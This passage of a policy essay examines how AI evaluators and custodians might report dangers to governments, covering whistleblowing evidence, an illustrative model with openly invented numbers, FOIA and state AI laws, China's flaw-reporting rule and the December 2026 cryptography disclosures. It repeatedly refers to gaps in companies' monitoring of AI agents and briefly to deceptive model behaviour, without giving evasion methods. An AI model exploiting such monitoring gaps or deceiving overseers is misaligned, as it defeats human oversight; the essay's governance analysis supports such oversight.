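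Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. AI staff may be more frightened than these whistleblowers were, but the samples also differ, since a researcher looking for well-documented cases will mostly find people who gave their names. Beri found that speaking up damaged careers in between 43% and 57% of cases, and that four of the 30 people received death threats. His study covers only those who spoke up, so it can't show how many kept quiet.

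Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that they will be reluctant to share stress test results that suggest weak safeguards. These are the results an escalation rule would cover. The prediction is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### A model with invented numbers

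A simple formula can show how much candour a duty could afford to lose:

Expected harms averted = S × r × [d × g + (1 − d) × c]

S is the number of serious dangers, and r is the share that sources tell the custodian about. The custodian passes a share d of those to the government, which has a chance g of averting the harm. If the custodian doesn't tell the government about a danger, it and the source have a chance c of averting the harm.

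The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 serious dangers. The government averts 80% of those it hears about (g = 0.8), and the custodian and source avert 40% of those they handle without it (c = 0.4). If the custodian may report dangers to the government but doesn't have to, sources disclose 60 to the custodian, who reports a fifth of them. Under a narrow duty to report only grave and confirmed dangers, sources disclose 50, but the custodian reports three-fifths of them. Under a duty to report everything, sources are frightened into disclosing only 20.

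| Rule | Told to the custodian | Passed to the government | Averted by the government | Averted without it | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 60 | 12 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Narrow duty | 50 | 30 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Broad duty | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The narrow duty does best, but not by much, and the result depends mainly on r. If the duty cut the number of dangers that sources disclose by a quarter, from 60 under a permission to 45, it would avert no more harms than the permission. If disclosures halved, as aviation reports did in Denmark and the Netherlands, it would avert only 19.2 harms. Those falls followed publicity and a prosecution, however, and a confidential warning to an official should frighten sources less.

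The broad duty would do as well as the narrow one if sources still disclosed 40 dangers, and would be the best of the three if they disclosed more. A complete ban on telling the government could match the narrow duty only if sources disclosed 80.

The permission would also do better than the narrow duty if the government's chance of averting a harm fell from 80% to below about 62%. The NRC's slowness at Peach Bottom makes this a realistic possibility. Defenders of INPO could also argue that private pressure works better than the model assumes. If the custodian and source could avert just over half the harms on their own, the permission would do better.

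The formula makes both duties look worse than they are in one respect, because it assumes that nobody averts a danger the custodian never hears about. Companies fix many problems without telling anyone. If they averted a fifth of the harms they kept from the custodian, the totals would be 36.8 for the permission, 42 for the narrow duty and 32 for the broad one. But the formula also treats all dangers as equally bad. Sources would probably hide the worst ones first, since those are the ones a narrow duty covers, so the table would make the narrow duty look better than it is.

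### What would keep companies talking

A company grants access before the evaluator has found anything, so if it is unclear what triggers the duty to report, the company may treat a narrow duty as a broad one. The Danish regulator gave each group of reporters its own list of situations to report, so a controller could look up what he had to report.

Telling the source first should also help. In the example, the narrow duty covers 30 of the disclosed dangers. Suppose the custodian warns each company that it will go to the government unless the company acts, and in response the companies fix 15 of the 30 completely. The custodian reports the other 15, and the government averts 12 of those harms. Including the eight harms averted among the dangers outside the duty, the total rises from 32 to 35. Companies might also disclose more, because they could avoid a report by repairing the fault.

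Limits on how the government may use a report could matter even more, given how controllers reacted in Denmark and the Netherlands. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that safe harbours from liability could encourage companies to report risks early. They also favoured sharing general findings widely but giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. A company would have less reason to keep an evaluator out if it knew her report would describe one flaw and reveal no trade secrets.

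These effects would matter less if companies had to share information with the custodian. If sources disclosed 60 dangers under every rule, the broad duty would move from last place to first, averting 48 harms, compared with 38.4 for the narrow duty and 28.8 for the permission. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that American health care missed incidents because it relied on voluntary reports, and they recommend combining these with compulsory ones.

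In air traffic control, more than one person usually sees an event, which gives mandatory reporting an advantage it would often lack in AI. When a controller lets two aircraft get too close, the pilots may notice and have to report it. SKYbrary explains that a pilot's report will not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the event too. The controller therefore has a strong reason to report before knowing whether anyone else has.

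When an AI company runs a test on its own computers, there is no outside witness. An outside evaluator could be one. A rule could then protect the company from penalties for a danger only if the company also reported it. Once the evaluator had found a hole in the monitoring, the company would risk more by keeping quiet than by reporting it.

### The incentive not to look

A company that must share every danger it finds can still choose to look less hard for them. It might cancel a test, ask a narrower question, or tell its engineers to discuss problems by phone instead of writing them down.

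Companies already have some reason to avoid documenting dangers. A review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond may help to prove negligence in court, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger when no rule requires them to keep any. It cites a legal guide that advises companies on how to write documents to minimise the risk of litigation. An escalation duty would add to this incentive, because each discovery could also lead to a report.

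In the model, r combines how many dangers companies discover with how many of those they disclose. Suppose that under a permission companies discover 80 of the 100 dangers and tell the custodian about three-quarters of them, which gives the 60 in the table. Now suppose a law requires companies to tell the custodian everything and the custodian to pass it all on. If companies respond by looking less hard and discover only 40 dangers, the government averts 32 harms, the same number as under the narrow duty. If they discover only 30, it averts 24, fewer than under the permission.

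Not looking for a danger is also worse than hiding one, because a company that hides a danger from its evaluator still knows about it and may fix it. The company in the opening case might give its evaluator the access it had promised but exclude its monitoring software from her review. The hole would still be there, and even the safety lead who dismissed her warning would not know about it.

The obvious remedy is to require companies to look for risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to document how they manage risks and having outsiders examine the documents. Courts and the public could then judge how careful a company had been, and a company with sparse records would have trouble defending itself. A law could also list safeguards that developers must test before relying on them, including the software that monitors their agents.

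A company could still run a required test badly, since a weak test is less likely to reveal anything the company would have to report. So an evaluator should be free to choose some tests herself and to repeat the company's own. If the company refuses, she should be able to say publicly which safeguards she could not examine, without revealing how they work. Penalties could also be heavier for skipping a required test than for running it, finding a danger and reporting it.

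## What the government may do with what it is told

Suppose the evaluator who found the hole in the monitoring writes to a government office, under a contract or a law that allows her to. The office could publish her letter, punish the company, pass the letter to other agencies, exploit the hole for its own purposes, or do nothing. American law now protects a company's information from publication fairly well, but it protects the company less well from punishment. The new state AI laws do not limit what an intelligence agency may do with a report it obtains.

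### Publication

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. One exception covers "confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. As NRC staff acknowledged to GAO, their agreement with INPO could not override this law, so the secrecy of INPO's reports depended on how the courts interpreted "confidential".

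In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group Ralph Nader had founded, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on events at plants. Under a 1974 precedent, an agency could withhold such information only if publishing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC won in the trial court, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed to hear the appeal as a full court in an order in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991).

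In 1992 the judges decided, by seven votes to four, that the NRC could keep the reports secret. They retained the old test for information that companies must hand over, but adopted an easier one for information that companies volunteer. The government can withhold volunteered information if the supplier would customarily keep that kind of information from the public, as INPO clearly would.

The judges reasoned that a government with the power to demand information can still get it after making earlier disclosures public, though perhaps in a less reliable form, whereas someone who volunteers information can stop providing it. The Critical Mass group objected that an agency and an industry could now keep information from the public by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency might have demanded. The court answered that the act does not oblige agencies to use their powers in whatever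 way makes the most information public. The court may be right about the law, but the group's objection is reasonable, and it applies to AI too, since the White House has so far relied on voluntary pledges.

For the next 27 years, requiring a report instead of merely permitting it could make it harder for the government to keep the report secret. If the evaluator's contract had only allowed her to write to a federal agency, her letter would have been voluntary, and the agency could have withheld it because AI companies don't normally publish ways to evade their own monitoring. If a statute had required the letter, the agency would have had to show that releasing it would likely harm competition or the agency's own supply of information. A hole in the monitoring is embarrassing, but it isn't obvious that a competitor could profit from it.

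The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the department did not appeal after losing in the trial court, but a grocers' association did and eventually won. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". Nobody has to prove substantial competitive harm any more, and the same test applies whether or not the law compelled the owner to supply the information.

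Six justices formed the majority, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. The other three would still have required proof of genuine harm. They included Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had dissented in the INPO case.

The promise of privacy now matters more than whether the report was compulsory. The Court left open whether information could be confidential without such a promise, so a law that requires reports should include one. Congress could also exempt the reports by name, which the disclosure act allows. Some showing of harm is still needed, because a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold a record only if it foresees harm from releasing it. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that, for business information, this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. A developer with an unfixed gap in its monitoring could probably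 show that.

The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the broader protection might make some companies more willing to give the government information. But a federal official can now keep a company's report from the public largely by promising confidentiality, and the people in danger may never learn that there is a report they could request.

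The federal act does not bind the states, which have their own disclosure laws. According to Counsel Stack, California exempts incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from protected employees. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports and assessments. An evaluator's letter about a hole that no agent has used fits none of these categories, so a state office could withhold it only under a more general exemption, such as one for trade secrets. A state that wants evaluators to write such letters should expressly exempt the letters from disclosure.

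### Punishment

When pilots report to NASA, a federal regulation stops the FAA from using most of those reports against them. The reporting provisions in California and New York give AI developers no such protection. New York's office must consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

Congress has already made a stronger promise to companies that report cyberattacks. A 2022 law provides for companies to report serious attacks on critical infrastructure to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It bars governments from using information obtained solely from a company's report to penalise that company. It also keeps the report out of court as evidence. Officials can still act on what they learn elsewhere, and they can use the report to pursue the attackers.

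An AI law could copy this for companies that report their own problems. A company that ignored its evaluator until she reported the problem to the government deserves less protection. The state could still leave the original flaw unpunished, and fine the company only if it refused to fix the flaw after an official asked. This would let a careless company escape punishment for one mistake, but the state would be more likely to learn about it.

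### Passing the report on, or leaving it in a drawer

California lets its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of documents they may send does not include the summaries of risks from internal use. The office must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

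Arnold and Llerena object to restrictions like this. They argue that most of the work of reporting is done once a company has produced the information, and that the benefit depends on whether the information reaches someone who can act on it. They say a report about surprising deceptive behaviour would be much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They expect the federal government to have the national security expertise and authority that states lack.

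The gap in the monitoring illustrates their complaint. California's office would learn of the gap, if at all, from an internal-use summary, which it has no express power to pass on. The office, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, would have to judge for itself whether an AI company's monitoring was good enough.

New York's version is better in this respect. Its office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government entities, and a report stays exempt from disclosure under the state's records law after the office shares it.

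Neither state's list mentions other developers, who may have the same flaw. California's office will publish a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information about incidents from January 2027, and New York's will do the same from January 2028. Both must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. A company with the labelling gap that METR found at Anthropic could wait a year for the report and then find it too vague to help. NASA, by contrast, alerts an airport as soon as a pilot reports a hazard there. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

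If the federal government creates its own reporting rule, each state may accept it as a substitute, provided it is at least as strict as the state's rule. New York requires a developer that uses the substitute to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so it could have to rely on federal officials to tell it about dangers at companies based in the state.

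Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who handles the information, including the European Commission and national authorities, to keep it confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. But the article expressly allows them to exchange information and issue warnings. They may also share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that American officials could benefit from such sharing.

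The European approach seems better than California's because information remains protected when officials share it between offices. But sharing also means that more people read the information, which increases the risk of a leak. Article 78 also does not stop the Commission from fining a company based on what it reads.

Even a well-informed office may be slow to act, as the NRC was at Peach Bottom, or do nothing. California's reporting provisions don't require its office to act on a report after reviewing it. A law could at least require an official to answer in a signed letter. An official who had to explain why the government was doing nothing would probably read the report first. When American accident investigators make a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will follow it. An evaluator who reports a concern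 ten days before a release would need an answer within a day or two.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, which is often too little time to repair them. The rule also restricts researchers from publishing a flaw before a repair exists, and from telling any foreign organisation other than the product's maker about an unpublished flaw.

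That November, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that much of the world's software used. The company told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, which is what security researchers normally want. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

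A government that learns of a flaw before it is fixed can use it to break into computers. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the Chinese reports with a national emergency response centre, whose partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and thought the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year.

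This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence could obtain the reports and weaker evidence that it used them. Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council report traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack, and hacking groups may have started using more unknown flaws for other reasons. But an intelligence service with a steady supply of unrepaired flaws would be unlikely to ignore them.

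The United States faces the same temptation as China. Its National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. The agency failed to secure its tool for exploiting the flaw, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

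One advantage of an AI escalation rule like the one Charnock and colleagues propose over the Chinese rule is that the company hears about the flaw before the government does. The company can then fix the flaw so that a spy agency can't use it against the company's own systems. Other companies with the same flaw would remain exposed until someone told them.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

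In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the American government about a dangerous AI capability and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies were reporting their own discoveries, so no custodian had to break a promise, but the case still shows how a government may behave when it receives such information.

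According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast. Google did the same to a lesser extent. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

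Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and both said Google had all but stopped in November. In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause, but they endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

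On 2 December, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA and CISA told the public in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, after which the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

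Some of this went well. The government warned people to replace the weak cryptography, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. Neither the government nor the companies published the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. VandeHei considers the whole episode smart and proactive.

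But the NSA may want more than a warning. Reuters' sources said it was considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking and require industry researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A first look would help the NSA protect American systems, but it would be equally useful for reading other people's messages. None of these accounts alleges that the NSA has exploited the weaknesses.

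Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He may be right over several years. A pause of a few months could still help if people used the time to replace weak systems, and if nobody else was close to the same discoveries. The second condition is doubtful. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third might too, and one of Reuters' sources noted estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

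The clearances could keep foreign researchers from reading their own work. One source said this might happen to some cryptographers who are not American if the government classified their research. An outside evaluator from abroad could likewise lose the right to read the finding she had reported.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. The argument is reasonable for encryption, but it would be easy to extend to hacking, biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Governments care about those too, and evaluators spend much of their time measuring AI's abilities in these areas.

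### One government with a head start

A general duty to tell would give one government early knowledge of what the strongest AI models can do. If every evaluator had to report each dangerous capability a model reached, officials in Washington would receive a running list of the most useful new weapons and hacking tools, often before anyone else outside the companies knew they existed.

Officials may also have some control over which models reach the public. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, a government could secretly withhold a model from the public as too dangerous while its own agencies used it against foreign rivals or domestic opponents, and voters would not know to object.

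Without a duty to tell, a few companies would still have this knowledge, and voters can't remove their executives. An elected government has a better claim to know about a danger to the public than a company that hopes to sell the product. The worry is about any single recipient that acts in secret, whether public or private.

Another reason to base a custodian's duty on failed safeguards, and not on capabilities alone, is that it would reduce this problem. The evaluator's letter about the monitoring describes a broken safeguard. It doesn't have to explain how good the company's agents are at hacking, and it is of little use to a spy once the company has repaired the safeguard. But a report that a model has learned to break into well-defended networks remains valuable to an intelligence agency for as long as the ability is rare.

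### Limits on the recipient

Sending reports to a civilian office would help, but less than it appears. China's reports go to a civilian ministry, but their use depends on where the ministry sends them. American companies told both a civilian office and the NSA about the cryptographic weaknesses. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. If that is even roughly true, a civilian office would soon have to ask the NSA for help. The office could let NSA experts read a report on its premises without taking a copy, as NRC inspectors do with INPO's reports. The experts would still remember what they had read, but they couldn't search or circulate the report afterwards.

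If several offices received a report, no single one could suppress it or be the only one to benefit from it. An evaluator might write to a federal office and a state one on the same day, or an American company's report might also go to an allied government. But more people could then leak the report, and the recipients might contradict one another in public, as the warnings in December did. One office could speak for all of them, as long as the others remained free to object if it said nothing.

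A use restriction could allow the recipient to use a report only to get the danger fixed and to warn others who face it. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce against a secret agency. A pilot would know if the FAA punished him on the basis of his own report, but a company would probably never learn that an intelligence agency had used its evaluator's report to break into a foreign network. Restrictions on secret agencies therefore depend on someone outside the agency being able to check how it uses the reports.

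A log would let a legislative committee or a judge check how each office used a report. The office would record who read it, when they read it, where they sent it and what they did about it. The log would also discourage private misuse. For months, an unknown number of officials and employees knew something that would later move the price of bitcoin, and anyone investigating suspicious trades would want to know who they were.

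The log would itself need protection, since foreign spies would want to steal a list of unrepaired flaws at AI companies. It should identify each report by number and leave the details elsewhere. Legislators who found something wrong might be unable to tell the public if the information was classified. A judge could order an agency to stop, but only if someone with access to the log brought the matter to court.

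Delayed publication would limit how long any government could keep its advantage. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline could work for holes in an AI company's monitoring, given how quickly Anthropic fixed one that METR found. Such a short deadline would be dangerous for the cryptographic weaknesses, because much of the world will take years to replace the affected systems. For those, the government can announce that a weakness exists but keep the method secret for longer, which is roughly what happened in December.

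Any fixed date will sometimes be too early. The law could let officials ask a judge for more time, but they would have to state what still needed repairing and who was repairing it. Otherwise, an agency that had found its own uses for the flaw would have good reason to ask for another 90 days.
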